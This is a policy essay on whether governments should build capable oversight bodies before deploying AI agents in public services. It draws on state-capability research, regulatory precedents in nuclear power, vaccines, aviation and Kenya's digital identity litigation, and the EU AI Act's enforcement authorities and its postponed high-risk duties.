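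The analogy is weaker in democracies. Carothers wrote in 2009 that elected governments often neglect the rule of law, but that it does not structurally conflict with their hold on power. An elected minister may find a regulator embarrassing without fearing that it will bring down the government. But in Democracy Paradox's *Tom Carothers Says We Misunderstand Democratic Backsliding* (2025), he attributed the decline of democracies less to poor services than to "the failure of democracies to constrain power". A government's democratic record therefore gives only limited reassurance that it will build an oversight body after deploying AI.

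### Regulators that exist only in form

A minister who needs a regulator before deploying AI may build one that has the structure of a regulator but doesn't do the work. In *Capability Traps?*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010) called this isomorphic mimicry, adapting a term from the sociology of organisations. The institution copies the form of a successful one elsewhere without performing the same function. It can survive for years because organisations can earn legitimacy either by getting results or by adopting a structure that outsiders respect. Aid donors encourage mimicry when they reward new laws and organisation charts.

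Mozambique reformed its public finances in this way. Its system had new laws and modern software, and it compared well with almost every other in Africa by the standards donors used. But it averaged a B on measures of its formal rules and a C on measures of what officials did. Officials said the new system required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

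*Building State Capability* (2017), a book by the same three researchers, gives a simpler example. Nearly every country has signed a postal convention that requires it to return undeliverable foreign letters within 30 days. Researchers sent ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none in that time. The rule could not explain the difference because it was the same everywhere.

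A precondition could encourage the mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues describe, by rewarding any government that can show it has a regulator. They did not discuss AI regulators, but their account strengthens the case for testing what the regulator does.

The postal experiment also suggests how to test it. The post offices did not know about the experiment, so they could not assign their best staff to the task. Engineers could plant a fault in a test copy of the benefits agent. A parliament's audit office could then send a regulator an ordinary-looking complaint about the fault and count the days until somebody found the cause. Staff could not rehearse for this test as they can for an announced drill, so they would have to take every complaint seriously to be sure of passing.

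Copying can sometimes work. Pritchett and colleagues noted that washing hands can prevent infection even if people don't know why it works. A new regulator could probably copy another country's rules on what an agent's logs must contain and benefit immediately. The judgment needed to decide which log entries are suspicious would be harder to copy.

### Asking too much of a new body

Pritchett and colleagues' second explanation for failed reforms was premature load bearing, which means placing demands on an institution before it is strong enough to meet them. They compared it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge. The scaffolding collapses, and the builders have to start again.

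The load on an organisation depends on its officials' incentives as well as the number of cases. Pritchett and colleagues distinguished what an organisation can do in ideal conditions from how well it performs under stress, and stress is greatest when officials would gain by ignoring the rules. Importers will offer large bribes to a customs officer who must collect a high tariff. If the tariff also has many rates and exemptions, the officer can take a bribe and record the goods in a lower-rate category, which is hard for anyone to check. A weak customs service could enforce a low, uniform tariff more easily.

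The researchers suggested that performance may collapse beyond some level of stress rather than decline steadily, because each official's willingness to follow the rules depends on whether colleagues do. The organisation may then settle into a new purpose, such as collecting bribes. Training more staff doesn't necessarily help, since the trained staff face the same pressure. The researchers called the sudden collapse a conjecture and illustrated it with diagrams rather than measurements.

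The customs example suggests that a precondition with five tiers and a long list of exemptions would leave a new regulator to settle classification disputes with the departments that control its budget. A simple rule covering any system that decides, ranks or recommends action on an individual's claim would delay some harmless tools, but a small staff could apply it.

The number of systems matters too. Suppose a regulator can thoroughly examine four systems a year. If the government uses four, the regulator can examine each one annually, and the average time between a fault appearing at random and the next examination is six months. If the government uses 12, the regulator examines each one every three years, and the average rises to 18 months. If Pritchett and colleagues are right about collapse, the result could be worse, because overstretched staff may start approving systems they haven't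 examined. Data protection authorities with too many complaints have already given up some of their inspections.

A government could therefore limit the number of covered systems to what the regulator can examine in a year, and raise the limit as the regulator grows. Ministers who want more systems would have a reason to fund the regulator, but also to press for quick, shallow examinations, so someone outside the government would need to repeat a sample of them. Pritchett and colleagues listed matching policies to existing capability as one option that might work, but said professionals often find it unattractive.

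*Building State Capability* argues that good institutions result from success more than they cause it, so it does not support giving a regulator nothing to do. It recommends starting with a problem that local people consider important, trying a solution and adjusting it repeatedly, an approach called problem-driven iterative adaptation. A regulator could start with complaints about an existing fraud score and move on to one small AI deployment. A strict requirement that oversight capacity exist before deployment would allow the first step but block the second until the regulator functions.

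### How long capability takes to build

Even if waiting is the right choice, it matters how long the wait might be. *Capability Traps?* used ratings of how well governments work to calculate how long weak states would need to catch up if they improved as fast as the 20 fastest-improving countries.

| Improvement | Years, by an index of government effectiveness | Years, by an index of quality of government |
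|---|---|---|
| From Haiti's level to that of the median developing country | 14 | 26 |
| From Haiti's level to about Mexico's | 24 | 36 |
| From Somalia's level to Singapore's | 87 | 67 |

These figures are optimistic. At its average pace since independence in 1804, Haiti would need more than 600 years to reach Singapore's level on the first index. The researchers described such calculations as arithmetic rather than forecasts.

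The 2017 book extended the exercise to 102 developing countries. Only eight had strong state capability in 2012, and most of those were small. Of the 49 countries with weak or very weak capability, 36 had been losing it. At their recent pace, only three of the 13 that were improving would reach the "strong" level within 90 years.

The ratings rely heavily on expert judgment and put very different problems on one scale. One of the indices is also readjusted each year to keep the world average the same, so a country that improves only as fast as the others appears not to improve. The book's authors replied that another index, which is not readjusted this way, showed no general improvement either.

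A larger problem is that these figures describe whole governments, while a precondition requires one competent regulator. The book warned that capability varies widely within a country. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and runs the world's largest free elections, but struggles to provide basic education and health care. A country with a weak state might therefore build a good AI regulator within a few years by concentrating scarce engineers there. The book did not estimate how long it takes to build a single agency, so its estimates of decades are weak evidence of whether a two-year wait is realistic in the Netherlands or Britain.

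Arguments about the order in which states build institutions matter more for the poorest countries. If a regulator there depends on courts that enforce its orders and ministries that keep usable records, strictly requiring oversight capacity before deployment might postpone government AI for a generation. People in these countries may have the most to gain from a working system, but they may also be the least likely to receive compensation if it fails.

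### Good enough governance

Merilee Grindle, a political scientist at Harvard, objected to the number of reforms that poor countries had to make. In *Good Enough Governance* (2004), she counted the recommendations for better government in the World Bank's annual *World Development Report*. The 1997 report had 45 and the 2002–03 report had 116, although some overlapped. The reports gave little guidance about which mattered most or which should come first.

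Grindle proposed aiming for government that performs acceptably and does not significantly hinder development or poverty reduction. As evidence that this could be enough, Grindle cited the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who found that many supposed preconditions for development were consequences of it. Rich countries had grown considerably before they had professional bureaucracies, modern financial institutions or extensive welfare services. Even CIPE's *How Good Governance Got a Bad Name*, a defence of the wider agenda, acknowledged that Bangladesh had grown quickly despite corruption.

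This history shows that growth can come before good institutions, but growth is the wrong measure for judging a regulator. According to Chang's table, Britain had no modern regulation of child labour until 1878, long after it had industrialised. Children working in the factories needed that regulation even though the economy could grow without it. Similarly, a ministry could pay most claims faster without a regulator while its AI agent wrongly refused a minority.

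Grindle's idea is more useful as a warning against long lists of conditions. Each new condition for an AI regulator, such as a research team or a public education programme, may be sensible, but together they could delay a useful system for years. For a benefits agent in one district, a good enough regulator might need only access to the logs, the power to suspend the agent, and a few experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of claims again. Guidance for other agencies and international cooperation could wait.

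Grindle doesn't say whether that short list is sufficient. In *Good Enough Governance Revisited*, Grindle (2011) conceded that the concept fell short as a tool for working out what a particular country needs to do. According to notes of a talk published by ODI, a British think tank, the UK's aid department had asked what somebody in the field would do with it. Grindle suggested matching reforms to the kind of state. Burkina Faso or Honduras might start by expanding public services, while India or Mexico could attempt harder changes, such as transparent budgets. This approach could justify setting more conditions on an AI system in a rich country than on the same system in a poor one, even though claimants in both face the same harm from a wrong refusal.

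### Building markets and institutions together in China

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist who studies China, rejected the idea that either growth or good government must come first. In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap*, she argued that markets and governments change each other as they develop. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' (2017) summary of the process, China first used its weak institutions to build markets, the markets then stimulated the growth of strong institutions, and those institutions preserved the markets. Ang called the government's method "directed improvisation".

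According to Duncan Green (2017), in *Book Review*, China's income per person in 1980 was $193, lower than in Bangladesh, Chad or Malawi. If growth strictly required strong institutions, China should have stayed poor. Ang's evidence includes hundreds of interviews across the country, which can show how officials adapted where national statistics cannot.

Critics can question how much the case proves. A review of *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* in Asian Review of Books found the book's central point almost self-evident, at least for China. The book compares China with late medieval Europe and the United States before its civil war. Both later became rich, so the comparison can't show how often countries try the same approach and fail. The ratings in *Building State Capability* show China's state capability falling slightly between 1996 and 2012, while its economy grew rapidly. Either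 the ratings missed the stronger institutions that Ang described, or growth had stopped strengthening them by then.

Ang's account gives the best support in this literature for developing oversight capacity while AI is being deployed. It fits the argument that regulators learn from real systems, and suggests that governments can start on either one before the other is complete.

But the institutions in the three-step account protect markets, which Chinese leaders wanted, whereas a regulator of government AI protects people from the government. Carothers observed that China's rulers answered public anger about corruption with some legal reforms but kept restricting political competition, so developing markets and institutions together did not give China an independent check on its rulers.

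Building oversight alongside deployment also lacks the pressure that growing markets put on Chinese institutions. A ministry can process more claims without a better regulator, so legislators would have to create the need for one. For example, they could let the ministry extend the agent to a second district only after the regulator had re-examined a sample of decisions from the first and published the error rate.

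## Fields and courts that already require a regulator first

Legislators who want to make an AI system's expansion depend on the state of its regulator can borrow from industries that already do something similar. Vaccine makers can't sell to UN agencies, and airlines can't open new routes to the United States, unless their home country's regulator has passed an outside examination. Nuclear power has a softer arrangement. A Kenyan court imposed a similar condition on the government's own identity system, so that case is the closest precedent for a benefits agency that uses AI.

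### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the UN, divides starting a nuclear programme into three phases: deciding whether to pursue nuclear power, preparing to order a plant, and building it. The IAEA's *Milestones Approach* says the country must develop a competent, independent regulator, along with a coordinating body in government and a competent operator. The agency's checklist covers 19 issues. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, the agency classed 17 of them as "soft" matters, such as laws, planning and institutions.

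IAEA teams review a country's progress only at its own request, and the agency can't forbid anyone to build a reactor. One team reviewed the Philippines while the country's congress was still considering a bill to create an independent regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Philippines infrastructure review*. After a poor review, reactor vendors, banks and the governments that license nuclear exports may hesitate to work with a country, but the agency doesn't control their decisions.

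The United Arab Emirates created its nuclear regulator in September 2009, before ordering four reactors from a South Korean consortium that December. The regulator issued the first construction licence for the Barakah plant in July 2012 and the first operating licence in February 2020. The plant's owner had hoped to start in 2017 but postponed, partly because the operating staff needed more training.

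The agency allows 10 to 15 years for a country's first plant, so the Emirates were not slow. The regulator needed less than three years before it could take its first major decision, and that figure is more useful for a benefits agency. The Emirates had oil money and hired experienced foreigners, including a former senior official of the US nuclear regulator as the first director general. A poorer country would probably have taken longer.

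The regulator also didn't need all its skills at once. In 2012 it had to judge a design and a building site, and it had almost eight more years to learn to judge a control-room crew. A government could stage its approval of an AI agent the same way, with one decision before a shadow trial and another before the agent can refuse a claim.

### Vaccines

UN agencies such as UNICEF buy vaccines for poorer countries largely from a list that the World Health Organization (WHO) has approved through a process called prequalification. Two of WHO's four preconditions concern the regulator rather than the vaccine. The national regulator must have authorised the vaccine and taken responsibility for monitoring it afterwards. The regulator in the country of manufacture must also have reached a required "maturity level", so a company with a weak regulator at home can't apply, even if its vaccine is excellent.

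According to WHO's *Regulatory Agencies*, a functional regulator publishes its licensing requirements, monitors how vaccines perform in use, checks batches before release, uses a national control laboratory, regularly inspects factories and evaluates clinical performance. These are all activities, so a regulator with only a statute and an organisation chart would not meet WHO's description.

WHO scores regulators with its Global Benchmarking Tool. According to the Gates Foundation, which supported its development, the tool has about 300 indicators in nine categories, including laboratory testing, clinical trials and market surveillance. At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist. A level 2 regulator performs part of its essential work, a level 3 regulator is stable and functions well, and a level 4 regulator keeps improving. WHO (2026) requires at least level 3 in its current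 procedure for vaccines. It also lists the regulators that qualify, most recently in its *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026).

In slides for a workshop of vaccine manufacturers, Azatyan (2022) counted only 56 countries, or 29 per cent, at level 3 or 4. The number had been 50 in October 2018, so about six countries had qualified in three and a half years. That is slow, although many countries that make no vaccines have little commercial reason to hurry.

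Countries that want to export vaccines have a strong incentive to build a capable regulator. WHO first judged China's vaccine regulator functional in 2011, and two years later a Chinese vaccine won WHO prequalification for the first time. *Strengthening National Regulatory Authorities in Africa* (2025), a commentary by officials at the African Union's health agency and WHO, described stronger regulators as a critical step towards making more vaccines in Africa. A finance minister who cares little about inspections may still pay for them to get a vaccine industry.

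But a pass doesn't guarantee good oversight. China's regulator passed again in 2014. Four years later, inspectors acting on a tip found that the manufacturer Changchun Changsheng had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. The regulator had the power and skill to confirm the fraud after the tip, but its routine checks had not revealed it.

The rule also has a limit that matters for government AI. WHO can keep a vaccine off the list that UN agencies buy from, but it can't stop a government from giving that vaccine to its own citizens. The rule therefore protects people least when their own country's regulator is weak.

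### Aviation

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. It examines whether each authority meets international standards in eight areas, including legislation, qualified technical staff, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of known safety problems. It does not inspect the airlines themselves in these assessments. The FAA places authorities that pass in Category 1 and the others in Category 2.

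Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer FAA inspection, so passengers who have already booked aren't stranded. But these airlines can't add new flights, and US airlines can't sell seats on their flights under US airlines' own flight numbers. Under a similar rule for government AI, an agency whose regulator failed its test could keep using its AI agent in one district but could not extend it to a second.

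The freeze has led to hiring as well as new documents. In January 2014, when the FAA was about to decide on India's rating, the Indian cabinet approved the hiring of 75 more full-time inspectors. The FAA downgraded India 11 days later anyway and restored its rating after 14 months. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021, changed its aviation law and recovered the rating in September 2023. Thailand took more than nine years to recover its rating. Recovery times under the same penalty varied widely, so a government that adopts such a rule can't know in advance how long a failing regulator will need.

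Airlines' interests help explain why governments respond. While Mexico was in Category 2, its carriers could not add routes that their US rivals were free to open. This gave them a strong reason to want a better regulator, and they could lobby the government, which controlled the regulator's budget.

### Kenya's digital identity system

A Kenyan law that took effect in January 2019 created a national database to hold personal information on every citizen and registered foreigner, including fingerprints and other biometric data. Each person would receive a number, the Huduma Namba, and officials began a mass registration that spring. Kenya had no data protection law at the time. Parliament passed one in November 2019, after civil society groups had sued over the database and the court had finished its main hearings.

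In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), three judges of the High Court of Kenya allowed most of the scheme but struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. They reasoned that a data protection law needs effective enforcement, which in Kenya required appointing a data commissioner, registering organisations that handle personal data, and issuing detailed regulations. This part of their reasoning resembled a demand for a functioning regulator.

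The order at the end of the judgment was narrower. It allowed the government to proceed only if "an appropriate and comprehensive regulatory framework" was "first enacted". A government can enact such a framework without hiring any inspectors. The interior ministry soon published draft regulations for the database, and the Kenyan research centre CIPIT reviewed them in *The Draft Registration of Persons (NIIMS) Regulations 2020*.

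The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, was appointed on 16 November 2020, almost ten months after the ruling. The interior minister announced the rollout of Huduma cards two days later, before her office could have inspected a national biometric database. In The Standard's *Data commissioner laments Sh11m budget*, Kassait said the office had asked for 50 million shillings and received 11 million, or about $100,000. That allocation covered only part of a year, but the government had spent about 10 billion shillings, roughly 900 times as much, on the Huduma Namba by autumn 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*.

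The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for Kenya's constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai took the government back to court. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Jairus Ngaah of the High Court quashed the decision to roll out the cards because the government had not done a data protection impact assessment, which the new law required before any high-risk use of personal data. He ordered the government to do one before processing more data, and wrote that it had put "the cart before the horse" by collecting the data before it had a law to protect them.

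Kassait took part in the case but did not support the challenge, arguing that Ghai and the institute should have complained to her office first. The judge agreed about Ghai, but not about the institute, whose own data were not at stake. He also criticised her for relying on the Act's complaints procedure while denying that the Act covered data collected before it took effect. Her point about procedure was reasonable, since a regulator can't build a record if everyone goes straight to court. But if the judge had accepted it for both applicants, the decision would have gone to an office less than a year old, and the rollout might have continued in the meantime.

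Officials said they had issued more than 10 million cards by then. The Court of Appeal refused the government's request to suspend the order. The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety* reported that the judges found nothing to suspend because the state was already complying.

The next government replaced the Huduma Namba with a scheme called Maisha Namba. In December 2023 the High Court halted that rollout too, again for lack of an impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. A court lifted the halt in August 2024. Diarra (2026), in *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*, reported that the scheme was going ahead despite continued objections over data protection. Ibrahim (2026), in *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*, quoted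 an official saying the state had made more than 1.5 million national identity cards between January and May 2026.

Courts have not stopped every new system. In July 2026 two petitioners asked the High Court to suspend electronic logbooks for vehicles, partly on data protection grounds. *Bid to halt NTSA e-logbook rollout lands in court* (Kipkemoi, 2026) reports that the judge declined to treat the request as urgent or suspend the programme, and notes that the transport authority had already begun issuing the logbooks. If judges are more reluctant to suspend a programme that is already running, an agency benefits from launching before anyone sues.

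### Capacity or paperwork in Kenya

At first the condition produced mostly paperwork. By the time Kenya launched the cards, it had a statute, regulations and a commissioner, so it looked like a country with a regulator. Scholars of state-building call this isomorphic mimicry, which means adopting the outward form of a working institution without its capacity. Of the 11 senior managers listed in the office's 2024–25 accounts, only the commissioner, Kassait, had started before October 2021, the month of the second ruling.

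Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner later gained real capacity. Its annual report for 2024–25, published with the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, lists a budget of 860 million shillings, 78 times the first allocation. That year the office filled 12 posts, received 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988 of them. It inspected or audited 31 public bodies, one more than planned, and reviewed 76 impact assessments. Europe's data protection authorities, by comparison, told the EU's rights agency that public bodies seldom consulted them about risky projects.

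It is less clear what the office did with its findings. The annual report lists 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in one passage, but 16 and 20, respectively, in another. Neither count shows how many went to public bodies. In a November 2026 interview carried by allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), Kassait recalled that when the office first wrote to some institutions, they replied, "Who are you?"

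The data protection office is still short of money. The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan* put the cost of its 2025–2029 strategy at about 2.5 billion shillings a year, nearly three times the 2024–25 budget. The office warned that a 24-million-shilling shortfall could delay six regional offices, according to Radio Generation's *Parliament told Sh9.3 billion gap could stall digital superhighway projects*. Parliament approved Lydia Chelagat Sitienei as the second commissioner at the start of December 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya* (2026). This was about two weeks after the end of the six years the law allowed Kassait to serve.

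The rulings don't fully explain this growth. Parliament had created the office two months before the first ruling, so Kenya would probably have appointed a commissioner eventually. Most of the growth also came after the Huduma Namba had failed, when the court's condition no longer blocked anything. The rulings' clearer achievement was making the government assess risks it had twice ignored. It ignored them the second time three years after the commissioner took office, which suggests that the regulator either didn't notice or couldn't make the ministry act.

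### What makes a condition workable

The four cases differ in who judges the regulator and in what a government loses if the judge is dissatisfied.

| Case | Who judges, and by what test | What a failure costs | Time taken | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | IAEA team, on 19 published issues | Nothing directly | Under 3 years from regulator to first construction licence in the Emirates | When the country asks |
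| Vaccines | WHO, on about 300 indicators | Sales to UN agencies | 6 more countries qualified in 3½ years | Yes, as in China in 2014 |
| Aviation | FAA, on international standards in 8 areas | New routes to the US | 14 months in India, more than 9 years in Thailand | Yes, and a country can lose its rating |
| Kenya's identity system | High Court, on whether rules were in place | Permission to use the system | Almost 10 months to appoint a commissioner | Only if somebody sues |

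The aviation and vaccine rules are the strongest because whoever assesses the regulator controls something the government wants and has a reason to be strict. The FAA protects passengers on flights to the United States, and UN agencies would have to answer for a bad vaccine they had bought. Kenya's judges also controlled something valuable, but a government could meet their test on paper, and they could examine the regulator only when somebody brought a case.

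A government that deploys its own AI usually lacks most of these features. It can write the test, choose the judge and decide whether to go ahead, and no foreign buyer or airport stands to lose if the regulator is weak. An outside judge is the easiest missing feature to supply. A parliament's audit office could lead the assessment with a few engineers from foreign regulators, whose jobs don't depend on the minister. Some governments would refuse to show foreigners a welfare database, but the engineers could test the system with invented claims.

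The hardest thing to supply is a benefit that somebody else can withhold. Parliament could refuse to release money for new systems until the regulator passes, though a government with a majority could restore it. A development bank that pays for a ministry's software could set the same condition, but this could reward a regulator built to please the bank. The law could also provide that a refusal issued by an AI agent has no legal effect unless the regulator held a current pass that day. Any claimant could then rely on the rule in an ordinary appeal without having to show that the agent was wrong. A finance ministry would fear this rule because it might have to pay thousands of claims at once.

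Withholding the benefit would also change the vendor's interests. A company that sells an AI agent to a ministry normally gains nothing from a good regulator. If it couldn't sell the agent until the regulator passed a test, it would have the same reason as Mexico's airlines to lobby for a proper budget for the regulator. It would have as much reason to lobby for an easy test, so the test should be public and whoever judges it should not answer to the ministry.

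### A test modelled on the vaccine tool

Each of the six activities that WHO expects of a vaccine regulator has a close equivalent for an AI agent that decides claims.

| Vaccine regulator | AI regulator | What assessors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes licensing requirements | Publishes what an agent must achieve before use | Whether staff reject a sample application with a known defect |
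| Evaluates clinical performance | Evaluates a shadow trial | Whether staff can explain where the agent and caseworkers disagreed |
| Checks batches before release | Retests the agent when the vendor changes the model | The number of days between the last change and the retest |
| Uses a control laboratory | Runs a test copy of the agent | Whether staff find a planted fault, and how soon |
| Inspects factories | Inspects the ministry and the vendor | Whether staff can reconstruct a past decision from the logs |
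| Monitors vaccines in use | Has independent caseworkers decide a sample of claims again | The latest error rate, and what the ministry did about it |

Batch release is the most useful idea to borrow. Vaccine regulators check each new batch even if the last one was safe, and a new AI model should likewise be retested even if it is released under an existing product name. The retest need not be large. If a new model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims, a random sample of 60 valid claims has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong refusal. The regulator could then draw a larger sample to estimate the rate. Detecting rarer errors, or errors confined to a small group of claimants, would require a larger sample from the start.

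The scoring could follow WHO's four levels. The supervisor with a director and two lawyers would be at level 1, as Kenya's office was in November 2020. Under a tiered precondition, an agency would need a level 3 regulator before an AI agent could refuse claims, while a drafting tool would need none. The regulator's grade should be that of its weakest activity rather than an average. WHO also accepts that a regulator can function while relying on others for some of its work. A small country could use another country's test laboratory, as long as its own staff could examine decisions made under its benefits law.

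Three hundred indicators would be too many for a new office, which might spend its first two years preparing for the assessment. Twenty or thirty would be enough if most of them required staff to do something in front of the assessors. Documents are easier to check, but a regulator can buy a manual from a consultant. The assessors could return every two years and send an unannounced test complaint between visits.

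## Government AI and its overseers in 2026

A test for AI regulators is of little use in a country that hasn't appointed a regulator. Every EU member state was required to do so by 2 August 2025, a year after the AI Act entered into force. Each must have at least one market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify certain biometric systems and other products. Under Article 70, countries must give both adequate staff, money and equipment. The GDPR contains a similar duty, but many data protection authorities are still short of staff.

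### Counting Europe's AI authorities

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) reported that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries with both kinds of authority on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had appointed one of the two, drafted a law or made an announcement. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed no authority.

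Germany adopted a law that month making its Federal Network Agency the central AI supervisor, as ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported. A July press release, *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026), announced that the agency was taking up the role immediately. With Germany added to the nine, at least ten of the 27 countries had both authorities by the end of July.

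Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an undated web page, lists an office for the public to contact in eight countries, three of which had not finalized their choice. Only five of the eight are among the nine. Denmark is missing, although its law took effect in August 2025.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the international law firm CMS, concluded that member states had met their duty to name authorities. Its examples include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Most of the authorities seem to be offices that already check products such as toys, lifts and fertilisers, and that may now have to deal with AI inside them. A recycling agency won't examine a system that decides disability claims, so Greece can have authorities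 on this list and still have nobody to supervise its benefits ministry.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries, three of them outside the EU. Its database also describes a central AI supervisor in each of Austria, Belgium and Estonia, although those three countries had made no appointments as of June. They may have made them over the summer, or the database may include bodies that governments have only proposed.

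| Source | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | June 2026 | 9 countries | Countries that have appointed both kinds of authority |
| European Commission | Undated | 8 countries | Countries with a public contact point, 3 of them provisional |
| Cabas Arráiz | September 2026 | 41 authorities | Market surveillance authorities, perhaps including proposed ones |
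| CMS | Undated | About 2,000 authorities | Mostly existing product-safety offices |

### What the new authorities can do

On paper, a market surveillance authority has most of the powers that a regulator of government AI would need. It can demand documents and data, monitor systems remotely, order corrections and impose penalties, and anybody can complain to it. In some circumstances it can also read a high-risk system's source code. CMS thought that power excessive in most cases, and expected most authorities to find the code too difficult to interpret. The code would also reveal little about why an AI agent refused a particular claim, and a test copy of the agent and its logs would be more useful.

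Independence is a greater concern when the system belongs to the government. The Act requires the authorities to be independent and impartial, but Hungary appointed its minister for enterprise development. That minister would have to investigate a cabinet colleague if the benefits ministry's AI agent went wrong. Denmark's coordinating authority is its Agency for Digital Government, although its data protection authority and court administration also have supervisory roles. Cyprus and Lithuania chose their communications regulators, which have experience confronting large companies but little reason to know benefits law.

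A formal appointment is therefore a poor guide to how well a country protects claimants. Spain is not among the nine because it had only proposed a notifying authority, yet it set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the Act existed. A claimant may be better off in Spain than in Hungary. The Netherlands published its draft law only in April 2026, more than five years after the childcare benefits affair brought down its government. The draft divides the work among ten authorities.

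The Act also gives a role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality commissions. All 27 countries have named theirs, 208 in total by CMS's count. Naming an existing ombudsman is easier than paying for a new inspectorate, which may explain the better record. These bodies can obtain documents that companies and agencies keep under the Act, but a July 2026 amendment requires them to request these from the market surveillance authority. In a country without such an authority, they have nobody to ask, though they keep any powers they have under other laws.

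### The AI Office's evaluation unit

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which underlie most AI agents. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

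Thirty-six evaluators are far more than most national offices are likely to have, but their job is to examine models rather than how ministries use them. A model could pass every test in Brussels and still reject valid benefit claims because a ministry's instructions leave out an exemption for carers. Finding that mistake requires someone who knows the country's benefits law.

The July amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the US law firm Orrick, described this as a shift towards central enforcement. The Commission had estimated that its proposed version of the change and a new testing scheme would together require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from other work.

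Central supervision makes sense when 27 countries would otherwise have to test the same product, but it could also split the work awkwardly. If a ministry buys a benefits agent from the company that made the underlying model, the AI Office may be responsible for it, while a national authority would supervise a similar agent from another contractor. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Using the earlier invented figures of 10,000 claims a month, with 2 per cent decided wrongly, 800 more people could receive a wrong decision before the authority got an answer.

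### Why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They cover documentation, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, so complying with them would produce much of the information an inspector would need. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on benefits or asylum. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2028. The EU published the amendment on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties were due to begin.

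The official reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Niestadt (2026) identified the same delays in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. These are reasonable grounds for giving companies more time. Without agreed standards, a vendor has to guess how much testing is enough and may spend heavily on the wrong work.

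Neither the original proposal nor the final law made the start date depend on whether the authorities were ready, although their lateness was one reason for the proposal. The proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have started the duties for Annex III uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards, guidelines or similar help were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The final law dropped the flexible start and kept 2 December 2027 as the start date.

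If the duties had depended on the authorities' readiness, governments would have had an incentive to appoint nobody, since that would have spared their own ministries. A weaker form of that incentive remains, because governments missed a deadline for appointing supervisors, and the delay then helped to justify postponing rules that apply to them as well as to companies.

The EU postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but not their deployment, so a ministry may put such a system into use in 2026 and 2027 without meeting them. Under a tiered precondition, the standards could still have come late, but the ministry would have had to wait for them and for the missing authorities. The Act's bans on certain practices and the GDPR apply in the meantime, so claimants still have some protection.

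The Commission expected its proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives it could meaningfully compare. It also expected no effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay the same. But a requirement that begins in 2027 can't help someone whose claim an AI agent wrongly refuses in 2026. The Commission also had an obvious alternative to compare. It could have given companies more time while keeping the original date for ministries, or at least for the simplest duties.

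Europe's data protection authorities suggested something close to the second option in a January 2026 joint opinion, which asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). A ministry doesn't need a European technical standard to tell claimants that an AI agent handled their claim. The authorities accepted that there were objective reasons for a delay, according to the National Law Review, but worried about its effect on rights and legal certainty.

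### Government systems that have until 2030

Some public bodies have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities this exemption ends on that date. The 2030 date applies only to these older systems, although Orrick's summary applies it to any AI system for public authorities. New high-risk systems must comply from December 2027.

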